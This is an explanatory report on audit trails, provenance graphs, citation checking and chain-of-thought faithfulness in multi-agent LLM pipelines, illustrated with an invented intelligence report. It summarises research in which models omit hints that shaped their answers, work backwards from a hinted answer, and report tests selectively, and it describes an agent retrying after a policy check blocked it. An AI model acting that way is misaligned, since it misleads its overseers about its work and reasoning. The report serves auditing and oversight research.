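| | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Instrumented if the store tracks versions, otherwise inferred |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | An item or step caused another step to happen | Instrumented if the software starts the step automatically, otherwise inferred |
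| | Depend on | A step would have gone differently without an earlier item or step | Inferred |
| Content derivation | Derive | One text is a transformation of another | Inferred or declared |
| Semantic support | Support | The content of one item justifies a claim or an action | Inferred or declared |
| | Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Inferred or declared |
| | Invalidate | Newer evidence of at least equal authority means that nobody may rely on an earlier item any more | Inferred or declared |

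The pipeline's software put summary 9 into the prompt for event 1,310, so it can log that the event used that summary.

Whether the summary supports the judgment depends on what the two texts mean, and the answer would be the same even if no agent had ever read the summary. A reviewer has to read both texts and decide whether the summary gives enough reason to accept the judgment. Wang and colleagues want reviewers to set the threshold for "enough" in advance and report how often they agree with each other, because otherwise nobody could reproduce the result.

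A log records what happened, but not what the judgment would have been without the summary. Finding out whether the summary changed the judgment usually requires running the step again with the summary removed or altered, although some security tools estimate influence by tracking how information flows through a system.

In practice, one of these relations can hold without the others. A step may use ten documents but depend on only one. The hint in the tasking message could have changed the invented judgment without giving any reason to believe it, and a correct graph would then contain "use" and "depend on" but no "support". If a summariser garbles a real article, its text derives from the article but is not supported by it. Similarly, a model can cite a passage that had no effect on its answer, or act on one it never mentions. A graph that uses the same arrow for all these relations would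 be worse than a plain log, because a reviewer could easily mistake something the agent merely read for evidence that supports its conclusion.

Only "derive" links to the original would reveal that documents 12, 27 and 41 repeat the same report. Support links would not, even if they were correct, because each document may support the claim when read separately.

### Gaps in current systems

Wang and colleagues apply their framework to 71 works and report three gaps. Few of the systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, finding faults and auditing. None of the 25 benchmarks they catalogue tests the complete chain, from evidence and tool results through memory to the final answer and the repair of errors. Descriptions of the systems rarely mention any protection against later changes to the record.

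No accepted benchmark measures how complete an audit trail is, so suppliers of multi-agent pipelines have no such score to show buyers. A benchmark would be hard to build because a log does not contain the events it missed. A tester would need a reference system that captures everything, and would have to score the supplier's log against it.

The survey's conclusions apply only to the works its team selected. The team started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions, so systems of a kind missing from the survey may still exist. The same people chose and rated the works, with no independent second rater. Seventeen of the 71 works were preprints without peer review, and these were concentrated in security enforcement and the monitoring of agents, where the survey finds the most pronounced gaps. The table behind the first gap lists only each system's main purpose, so some systems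 may do more than it shows. The finding about log protection is based on published descriptions, and a company could protect its logs without writing about it.

### How much detail to keep

An agency can record a pipeline at several levels of detail. A record of the whole run identifies the pipeline and models that produced each report, and the date. A record of each step lets a reviewer follow the hand-offs. A record of each tool call shows what the agents searched for and received, and a record of each claim links sentences to their sources. An agency can even trace individual words or tokens, but this takes far more resources.

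Storage is a minor cost for a pipeline that handles only text. The invented log of about 1.4 million words would take up less than ten megabytes. Labour costs far more. Checking the report's 28 claims and judgments against all 60 retrieved documents would mean judging 1,680 pairs of statement and source, which would take one person 56 hours at two minutes a pair.

Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary record of each step already captures "use" and "generate", and that recording every token would add neither "support" nor "depend on". They would log only the steps and spend the money on making the pipeline possible to rerun and on people who judge whether evidence supports claims. Their argument rests on definitions, and nobody has tested it by comparing two audits with the same budget. It seems right for the invented report, since token data wouldn't show where three newspaper articles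 came from.

Large steps weaken the argument somewhat. If the first analyst reads nine summaries and writes all four judgments in one model call, the log can show only that all nine summaries went in and all four judgments came out. An agency could instead have the agent write each judgment in a separate call, with only the relevant summaries in the prompt. The ordinary "use" records would then be much more informative, although the judgments might fit together less well.

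The other major drawback of a complete log is the risk to secrecy. The log gathers source material, search queries and unfinished conclusions in one place, which makes it a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) advises organisations to minimise sensitive content and favour metadata over raw text. By default, the paper's sample software records a hash of each request and response, a short code that identifies the text without containing it.

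Storing only hashes is sensible for a bank's chatbot but would defeat the purpose here. A hash of the tasking message could prove that nobody altered the message later, but no reviewer could find the hint in it. An intelligence agency would do better with another option that Ojewale and colleagues describe, in which the widely available log holds hashes and short summaries and points to a fuller log under stricter access controls. The few people with the clearance and the duty to read the full text could then still do so.

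### What logs miss

Some of what shapes a report never reaches the log, even when every setting is on.

A supplier can change a model without telling customers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded, so the record shows when the two names differ. It also warns that the recorded provider name may be wrong, because some services pass requests to models from other companies. But if a supplier alters a model and keeps its name, neither field changes. An agency could send the model a fixed set of test questions before each run and look for shifts larger than the usual variation between answers. This might reveal that something had changed, but not what.

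A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the material grows too long, the software around the model may cut or condense the oldest parts. Suppose the summariser sends the first analyst a caveat and the software drops it to make room. A reviewer reading a log of messages would see that the summariser sent the caveat and conclude that the analyst ignored it. To see that the caveat never arrived, the reviewer would need the exact prompt the model received.

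Memory causes a similar problem across sessions. Some agents keep notes from one job and read them in the next. If last month's run stored a note that a minister opposes foreign naval visits, this month's log may show that an agent read the note, but not where it came from or whether it is still true. Systems that track the influence of stored notes usually do so only within the current run, according to Wang and colleagues. To make the note traceable, the software would have to store the note's source, when it was written, any later changes, and any evidence that has since invalidated it.

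Logging software records only the work that passes through it. If an editor pastes a paragraph into a chatbot in another window, the pipeline's log has no record of it. Nian and colleagues point out that people and programs routinely copy the output of agents into emails, reports and other systems, which remove the record of its origin. When several companies each run part of a pipeline, each may hold only part of the log. Some suppliers also withhold a model's chain of thought or return only a summary of it.

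Logs also commonly omit retries. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and tries again with a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the rule. Similarly, an analysis team could run its pipeline five times and file only the log of the run it liked best. That log could be complete and accurate for its own run and still mislead readers about how firm the judgment was.

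A missing log entry is also ambiguous. If there is no record of the critic's review, the critic may not have run, or it may have run without being logged. Logging the start and end of each stage would help, because a start without an end shows that something is missing. Nian and colleagues treat the wider problem as unsolved.

When the record is lost, part of it may be recoverable from the text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test with every agent identifier removed, that fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, which is far too low to assign blame. The method also has to be in place before the agents start writing.

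### Protecting the record

Whoever keeps a plain log can edit it. This hardly matters when a developer uses her own log to debug, but in an audit, the log's keeper may be the one being audited. A tamper-evident record lets others detect later changes. An attested record also includes a verifiable statement of what produced it, such as a signature from secure hardware showing which software was running.

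The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for SHA-256, a common choice. The same text always gives the same string, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Each event's hash covers the event and the hash before it:

$$h(i) = H(h(i-1),\, e(i))$$

Here *e(i)* is the record of event *i*, and the chain starts from a fixed value, *h(0)*.

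Suppose that, in the invented case, the port stays open and someone edits event 1,200 to protect the team that built the summariser. The edited summary appears to warn that all three articles repeat one report. The edit changes *h(1,200)*. Each later hash covers the one before it, so every hash through *h(3,400)* changes too, 2,201 in total.

If the forger leaves the stored hashes alone, a checker who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at event 1,200. But a forger who can edit the log can usually replace the hashes too, so that the altered log passes the check. Recalculating 2,201 hashes takes an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second.

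A copy of *h(3,400)* that the forger can't reach would expose this forgery. The agency could deposit the hash with an outside party, such as an inspector general or a timestamping service, on the day it delivers the report. The outside party receives only the 64-character hash, which reveals nothing about the log's contents. If a dispute arises, a checker recalculates the chain from the agency's log and compares the final hash with the deposited one. A mismatch proves that the log has changed since delivery but doesn't show where. If the agency had deposited a hash after every hundredth event, 34 in all, the checker would find that *h(1,100)* still matches but *h(1,200)* doesn't, so the first change lies between events 1,101 and 1,200.

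An outside copy is also necessary to detect a shortened log. If someone deletes everything after event 3,000, the remaining chain is still consistent. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated a log, but the chain alone can't reveal this kind of deletion. They suggest outside timestamping as an extra safeguard, but they describe their sample software as using only the chain.

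Digital signatures make forgery harder because signing a record requires a secret key. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on a scale that starts at none and rises through logs that only accept additions, hash chains, and signed records. The scale has no level for storing a hash elsewhere. Signatures work well against an intruder or a single dishonest employee, but an agency that holds its own key can alter a log and sign it again. A hash stored elsewhere is therefore probably more useful than a signature for auditing that agency.

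A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the collector ran a search outside the logged system, the entries before and after it would still link correctly. The chain also gives an entry that was false when recorded the same protection as a true one. Wang and colleagues point out that an attested record may still contain a wrong judgment about whether evidence supports a claim.

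A checker who isn't allowed to read a secret event can't calculate its hash. The agency can avoid this problem by hashing each event's text separately and building the chain from those hashes. It can then give the checker only the hash of a secret event, and she can still confirm that nobody removed or reordered anything. However, she has to trust the agency about what that event says, even though it may be the most important one.

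### Proposals for audit-trail infrastructure

Two proposals from 2026 would build these ideas into shared software, so that each organisation does not have to invent its own logging.

Ojewale and colleagues propose three layers: small programs that capture events from existing tools, a store that chains the events together, and functions that let auditors search the store, verify it and export parts of it. Its most distinctive feature is that it records people's decisions alongside the software's actions. When someone approves a model, waives a safeguard or vouches for a dataset, the entry records who is responsible, the reason, and what the decision covers. Such an entry for the invented tasking message would identify a person for a forum to question, which a record of model calls does not.

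The proposal mainly follows a model through training, approval, release and monitoring, and covers little of the searches, hand-offs and retries within a single run. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the record provides a verifiable sequence of events, "not causal explanation". They have shown that the software works but have not yet studied how auditors use it or whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

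Nian and colleagues focus on the run itself and argue that an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their program, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, checks it against the rules, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It then writes a signed entry to a hash chain. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. If all 3,400 events in the invented pipeline went through such a check, the total delay would be about half a minute, so slowing the agents down is a weak objection to secure logging.

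The cost figures are more persuasive than the rest of the evidence. All the evidence comes from the team's own tools and concerns open-source projects. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the team had selected and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, but these results measure security more than audit quality. Aegis records which component acted last more reliably than who started the work. The team has not yet audited any deployed system from start to finish.

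Nian and colleagues offer an "Auditability Card" for immediate use, with six questions that a supplier can answer on one page. Five cover the actions and phases that the system records, the policies it can check, the chain of responsibility, and the protection of the log. The sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. On a sample card for Aegis, the team answered that it has no built-in recovery and depends on evidence from elsewhere.

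## Linking each claim to its evidence

A reviewer checking the main judgment of the invented port report would find the words "very likely" in one of the editor's last events. A chronological list doesn't show her which earlier events affected that wording, and a search that found nothing takes up as much space in the list as the document that settled the judgment.

A claim-to-evidence graph lets a reviewer trace a sentence in the report to the source passage that supports it, then to the step that retrieved or wrote that passage, and then to any check that an agent or a person made. The reviewer can also see at once when a claim has no link to a passage, whereas a list of events doesn't mark where evidence is missing.

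A reviewer still needs the log as well as the graph. Wang and colleagues treat the support links as one view of a run. This view leaves out the links that show how the run unfolded, and they point out that two quite different runs can have the same support view. They also allow for "candidate" links, where content may have passed from a document into a claim but nobody has established that the document supports it. A reviewer can use a candidate link to find passages to check, but she shouldn't count it as evidence until she has read both the document and the claim.

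### How LEDGER builds a graph

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), published in August, describes a working system of this kind. The system runs alongside an agent without changing how the agent works. It copies the session transcript, and then a second model, the tracer, arranges the records into a graph.

| Layer | Contents | How LEDGER makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, tool calls, their results, and the start and end of each turn | Fixed rules parse them from the transcript |
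| Evidence nodes | Small units of work, such as a command with its output, and objects such as files, tables and plots | The tracer's interpretation |
| Workflow nodes | Phases of the task: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate, claim | The tracer's interpretation |
| Links | Six types: frames, uses, produces, informs, checked by, supports | The tracer's interpretation |

Only the bottom layer is a direct record. The links are all inferred, including "uses" and "produces", which software could have recorded as the agent worked. A model adds a "supports" link when it infers from the session that a finding justified a claim.

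Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and they designed the system so that a reviewer can check the graph. Every node links to its underlying records. The interface also shows the tracer's own model calls, which helps the reviewer tell the agent's mistakes from the tracer's. When the parser reaches a transcript line it doesn't recognise, it logs the gap instead of dropping the line.

The evidence that this helps consists of two case studies, both with OpenAI's coding tool Codex running GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned a dataset of hourly air-quality readings and reported the daily pattern of each pollutant. The graph linked the final claim to the plot and tables, and those to the script, including its failed first run and the repair that followed. In the other, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. In its closing message, the agent reported one passing test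 run. The graph showed that an earlier run had tested the main behaviour, and that the agent had added and tested the handling of missing nodes only afterwards.

The system's developers ran these demonstrations themselves. They did not compare reviewers with and without the graph, so they did not measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors or save time. They list as future work testing whether rebuilding the graph several times from one session gives the same result.

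Both tasks also suited the method better than intelligence analysis would. A test of a program either passes or fails. If a critic agent approved a claim that ministers oppose naval visits, the graph would show the same "checked by" link, but the check would be one model's opinion of another's sentence. Each case study followed a single agent, whereas a pipeline of six would need to preserve the links through every hand-off.

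### Does the cited source exist?

A link between a claim and a source can be wrong in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not support the claim, or it may support the claim even though the agent never relied on it. Researchers have measured all three, with very different results.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether pages existed at the web addresses that ten commercial models and research agents had cited in answers to research questions. They requested each page and, if it failed to load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 per cent of addresses failed to load, and 3 to 13 per cent also had no saved copy and had probably never existed.

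Research agents invented a larger share of their web addresses than ordinary models with web search did, but mostly because of one product. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented about 13 per cent of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented under 4 per cent. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

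Newer models invent fewer citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also tested models released in 2026 on 1,000 prompts. It found that 1 to 2 per cent of citations were invented.

An agency that keeps a log can check with little effort whether a report's citations lead to real pages. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared the addresses in each report with the list of pages the system had retrieved, and discarded any that weren't on it. They also checked claims against the page text stored in the log, which avoids problems with paywalls and pages that have since changed. A program can do both for every report. Even without a log, when Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking addresses, the share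 of addresses that failed fell from between 5 and 16 per cent to under 1 per cent. A supplier whose citations all lead to real pages has therefore passed only a very easy test.

### Does the source support the claim?

Most citations that fail do so because the cited page doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports answering 130 research questions. They then fetched each cited page and had a language model judge whether it supported the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. If the 24 factual claims in the port report had one citation each and failed at those rates, between 6 and 15 of them would lack support.

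The judge marked a claim unsupported if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't address it, or if the judgment was uncertain, so an unsupported claim may still be true. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some of the sentences marked unsupported may be ones the citation wasn't meant to cover. The judge was a model, which the team calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions.

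The same study is a reason not to take a long log as a sign of thorough work. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as they read more pages.

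Hirsch and colleagues tested systems much closer to the port pipeline, with several agents that search, take notes and write. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one. On 20 tasks, three leading open-source systems scored 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 per cent. These scores are not comparable with Onweller's, because here a missing citation counts as a failure. People who repeated the team's automated classification of errors on 50 sentences agreed with it 76 per cent of the time, so small differences between scores mean little, but the gap between 58.7 and 7.1 is large enough to matter.

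The lowest-scoring system ran a small open model throughout, and its writing agent tended to invent precise statistics and cite sources that didn't contain them. In the middle-scoring system, the final report sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a document. An intelligence customer couldn't use such an endnote, and it would also break the ICD 206 rule that analysts cite the most original usable source.

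The log may also contain support for a claim that the report doesn't cite. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and compared each with everything the model had retrieved. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30 to 46 per cent of cases, and other citations in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of claims had support only in search results that the answer didn't cite. A reader who had only the answer would think these claims were made up, but a reviewer could use the log to find and add many of the missing citations.

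The share of unsupported statements varies so much between products that an average would mislead. In an audit of public research agents, *DeepTRACE* (2025) found a share of 12.5 per cent for GPT-5's research mode and 97.5 per cent for Perplexity's. An agency would have to measure its own pipeline on the kind of question it handles.

The pipeline could also be designed to preserve more of the evidence as it passes between agents. Hirsch and colleagues found that agents which summarised one document at a time made mistakes in under 1 per cent of sampled sentences in one system and about 15 per cent in another, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made them in 62 per cent. So they gave one system's writing agent the source excerpts instead of another agent's notes, and citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent on 50 tasks. Telling the writing agent not to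 use uncited information did about as well. With standard errors of three to four points, neither gain is certain, but both changes are easy to make. Passing on the excerpts also gives the reviewer source text to read when following a link from a claim.

### Did the agent rely on the source?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents it has just retrieved. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A customer deciding whether to believe a claim mostly needs a correct citation, while someone investigating how the pipeline reached its judgment needs a faithful one.

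Some systems write the text first and look for sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues point out that their citations can't reflect how the answer came about. A log can expose this because it shows when each document first entered the pipeline. If a claim was in a draft before any agent had retrieved the cited document, the claim didn't come from that document. But earlier retrieval doesn't prove that the draft relied on the document, because an agent may have had it in its prompt and ignored it.

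*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tests whether a model relies on the passages it cites, using a method that Wallat and colleagues devised. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence of its answer. The experimenters then copy four words of the answer into a passage the model didn't cite and ask the question again. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the experimenters added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

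The planted words caused the model to cite the passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9 per cent on a set drawn from other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported 12 to 57 per cent with a larger model, but did not check how often it would have cited those passages anyway. For one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan showed that this control rate was 100 per cent, so the raw figure could not show whether the planted words had any effect. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the model it was trained from.

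These rates call for caution because they come from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that couldn't search for itself. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the planted words are in the doctored passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that matching words can be enough to get a passage cited, but not that the original answer came from somewhere else.

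A more direct method is to remove the cited source and run the agent again. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, did this with an agent that explores a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The agent visited about twelve entries per question and cited about two. Its answers depended on the cited entries. Removing them changed 76 per cent of answers and cut accuracy from 76 to 36 per cent, while removing the same number of other entries at random changed 31 per cent of answers and did not reduce accuracy.

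Terrenzi and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that entries the agent visited but didn't cite affected its answers. Removing those entries changed 32 per cent of answers, hardly more than removing entries at random did, and the number of correct answers fell from 19 to 17 out of 25. Another experiment supports the conclusion better. When agents were left with only the entries they had cited, accuracy fell from 80 to 28 per cent in one version of the system, though only from 76 to 68 per cent in another. These results are a reason to keep uncited documents in the log, but with 25 questions they don't show much more than that.

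### When the model fills the gaps itself

Amani and colleagues found that at least 15 to 20 per cent of claims had no support in any citation or search result, and they suspect that the models drew these claims from training. These claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5 on ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Predictive Defense Blog, June 2026), practitioner Robin Dimyanoglu describes trying to automate structured analytic techniques, which private-sector teams rarely have time for. The pipeline used specialised agents for the whole job, from interviewing the person who needed the analysis to writing the finished report. It didn't work, and where the collected evidence had gaps, the pipeline filled them with material from the model's training.

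This account comes from one person, who built and judged the one system it describes. It can show that giving agents the job titles of an intelligence cell doesn't by itself stop them from doing this, but not how often it happens or whether a different model or stricter instructions would have prevented it.

A claim from training may be true, but it has no date or author, and a minister's position on naval visits, for example, may have changed since the model was trained. If the claim stays uncited, the graph shows a sentence with no evidence and the reviewer can ask about it. If a later agent attaches the nearest plausible article while tidying the draft, the reviewer can no longer see the gap. A pipeline should therefore allow claims to stay marked "no source found". Requiring a citation for every sentence encourages the kind of citation that Khan and Bhuyan's test was designed to catch.

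### One report counted three times

None of these tests would catch the port report's first hidden fault. Documents 12, 27 and 41 all exist, and each supports the claim that the government is preparing to close the port. The analyst agents read summaries of all three and may well have relied on them. Rerunning the pipeline without one of the documents could even be misleading, because the other two would still support the claim and the missing one would seem not to matter.

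These tests don't check whether the sources are independent of each other. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a judging model that treat independence separately. A claim passes the citation check if it has a real citation on the right topic, and whether two or more independent sources support it is left to other checks.

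The cost of missing the repetition is easy to work out. Start from odds of 1 to 1, as in the earlier calculation, but give each report less weight: it is twice as likely to appear if the port is going to close as if it isn't, which makes its likelihood ratio 2. Leave the other evidence aside. With three independent reports, the ratios multiply:

$$1 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$$

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, or 89 per cent. That is "very likely" on the ODNI scale, which matches the wording in the invented report to the customer.

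The multiplication is valid only if each report brings evidence of its own. In general, the ratio for the second report has to take the first as given:

$$O = O_0 \times L_1 \times L_{2\mid 1} \times L_{3\mid 1,2}$$

Here *O*₀ is the odds at the start and *L*₂|₁ measures how much more probable the second report is if the port will close than if it won't, now that the first has appeared. A newspaper that reprints whatever a news agency sends would have run the story either way, so its ratio is 1. The same goes for the third. The sum is then

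$$1 \times 2 \times 1 \times 1 = 2$$

which is 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The right word was "likely".

A report that repeats another can still add evidence. If the second newspaper's editor rang the port authority before printing, the article adds some, though less than a separate investigation would. With a ratio of 1.5 for that article, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75 per cent, which is still "likely".

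To make this correction, a reviewer needs to know where each document came from. The collector agent could store each article's credit line, author, time of publication and outgoing links. A program could then compare the texts for long shared passages. In the invented case, the record might look like this:

| Document | Recorded origin | Basis for the link | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | News agency report | The credit line names the agency | 2 |
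| 27 | The same report | Four paragraphs match document 12 word for word | 1 |
| 41 | The same report | The article links to document 12 as its source | 1 |

The newspapers declared two of these links, and someone inferred the other from the matching text. Any of them could be wrong, so the record should include each link and the basis for it. The reviewer then counts original sources instead of documents, so the news agency's report counts only once.

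This is probably the most valuable use of a provenance record in analysis, because the correction changes a word that the customer reads and acts on. Reviewers can make it without knowing what went on inside a model, and it would be just as necessary if a person had weighed the evidence. It takes reviewers time, but only for the few claims that a main judgment depends on.

### When the common origin is outside the log

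The method fails when nothing in the stored documents indicates a shared source. If the three newspapers had dropped the credit line and the pipeline had never retrieved the news agency's report, the matching paragraphs would still show that the articles had a common origin, though not what it was. But if three reporters each interviewed the same official and wrote separate stories quoting "a senior source", the wording would differ, no article would link to another, and the log would correctly list three documents by three authors. No comparison of the texts would show that all the evidence came from one person.

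Two secret reports under different labels can also come from one person, because agencies hide their informants' identities, even from many of their own analysts. Similarly, if an agent's model learned in training about an older story from the same official, its background knowledge would seem to confirm the new articles.

It is safest to record such origins as "unknown". Software that treats every web address as a separate source in effect records them as independent without anyone having decided that they are. If the origins are marked unknown, the analyst can calculate the probability for both cases and tell the customer that it lies between 67 and 89 per cent, depending on whether the three stories share a source. She can also ask someone who might know, such as the office that runs the informants or a diplomat who deals with the ministry.

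## How far the agents' written reasoning can be believed

The hint in the tasking message is harder to deal with than the repeated report, because comparing documents can't show whether the hint affected the judgment. A reviewer would naturally turn to the analyst agents' chains of thought, but these are only the agents' own accounts of their work. They could weigh the evidence for several pages and never mention what the customer hoped to hear, even if the hint had affected the judgment.

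Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits it into four conditions. Individual steps have to matter, so that reversing one would change the answer. The answer has to depend on the written reasoning rather than on a hidden motive. The text has to include every critical influence, though it doesn't have to describe every internal calculation. The steps should also be sound by the standards of the field, but the paper applies this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

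Monitorability is a weaker requirement. It is the degree to which a person or another model can detect a given behaviour from the reasoning. A chain of thought could omit half of what the model computed and still be monitorable for invented sources, as long as a reader could tell from the text whenever an agent made one up.

### How researchers test written reasoning

So far, researchers can trace a model's internal computation only in small case studies, so most tests change something and record what happens to the answer. Barez and colleagues use a school question that can illustrate the main tests: what is the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres? In a correct chain of thought, the model calculates the third side, 13, and adds the three sides to get 30.

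A researcher can plant a hint by asking a question twice, the second time with the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" in the prompt. If the answer changes from 30 to 32 and the reasoning doesn't mention the line, the reasoning has omitted something that changed the answer. This is strong evidence because the researcher added the line herself. But a single changed answer may be chance, so she has to compare how often the answer is 32 with and without the line over many runs. The test also covers only influences that somebody thought to plant.

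She can also cut the reasoning short, by stopping it after an early step or asking for the answer alone. If the model still answers 30, it didn't need the missing text. The text may still be accurate, because the model may have done the same sums internally. If the answer changes, the reasoning helped produce the original answer, but it may still omit an influence.

One way to test a model's written reasoning is to insert an error, for example by changing a step from 13 to 16, and make the model continue from there. If the correct answer is 30, an answer of 33 shows that the model relied on the altered step, while an answer of 30 shows that it ignored or corrected the mistake. The test shows whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the original text described how the model worked anything out.

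A researcher can also change the question in a way that should affect the answer, according to the model's stated reasons. If the model uses the method it describes, a reader can predict that sides of 6 and 8 will give 24. A wrong prediction means that the description was incomplete or false. This test is useful for forecasts because it works even when nobody knows the right answer. However, a reader who knows geometry could predict 24 without the model's reasoning, so the researcher has to compare the reader's predictions with those of someone who hasn't seen it.

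Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add a rewording test, which looks for information hidden in the exact choice of words. They want developers to report results from a set of tests because no single test catches every failure.

### What the reasoning leaves out

Barez and colleagues describe an early hint experiment that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The pattern never appeared in the models' explanations, which gave other reasons for the wrong option.

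In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and reworded the written reasoning of Claude models. The models' answers depended on this reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. The reasoning also seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models, according to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). A likely reason is that a more capable model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning.

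Later work tested reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in exam and science questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out a hint the model had used were longer than those that disclosed it, so a reviewer shouldn't take length as a sign of openness.

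Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers examined a model's internal workings. The prompt gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation, but it had worked backwards from 4 and chosen an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. An analyst who knows which conclusion the customer wants can work backwards in much the same way.

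Young repeated Chen's design with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 per cent of the time, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Two of the hints resemble pressures on an analyst. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 53.9 per cent of the time when the prompt attributed an answer to an expert, and 35.5 per cent of the time when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own earlier one. A pipeline that shows its agents last month's report applies a pressure similar to the second.

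These percentages are imprecise because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In another study of the same cases, Young found that three methods of classifying them gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the expert hints, the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A buyer therefore can't rank two models by comparing percentages from different papers.

A model's private reasoning and its final answer can also differ. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

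| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning does not** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The 55.4 per cent figure is rough. Some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear without any reference to the hint. The count also includes questions that the model would have got wrong in the same way without the hint. But some of the gaps are too large for these two problems to explain. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 final answers.

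In a pipeline, agents usually send each other only their final answers. If the same pattern holds there, an analyst agent could write in its private reasoning that the customer expects closure but leave this out of its draft, so the critic agent couldn't question it. A log of the messages alone would omit the only mention of that expectation.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compared the answers four models gave to 100 school maths problems with and without written reasoning. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer 46 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-v3.2 56 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 73 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 74 per cent. On most of the problems, then, three of the four models didn't need to write out their reasoning to reach the same answer.

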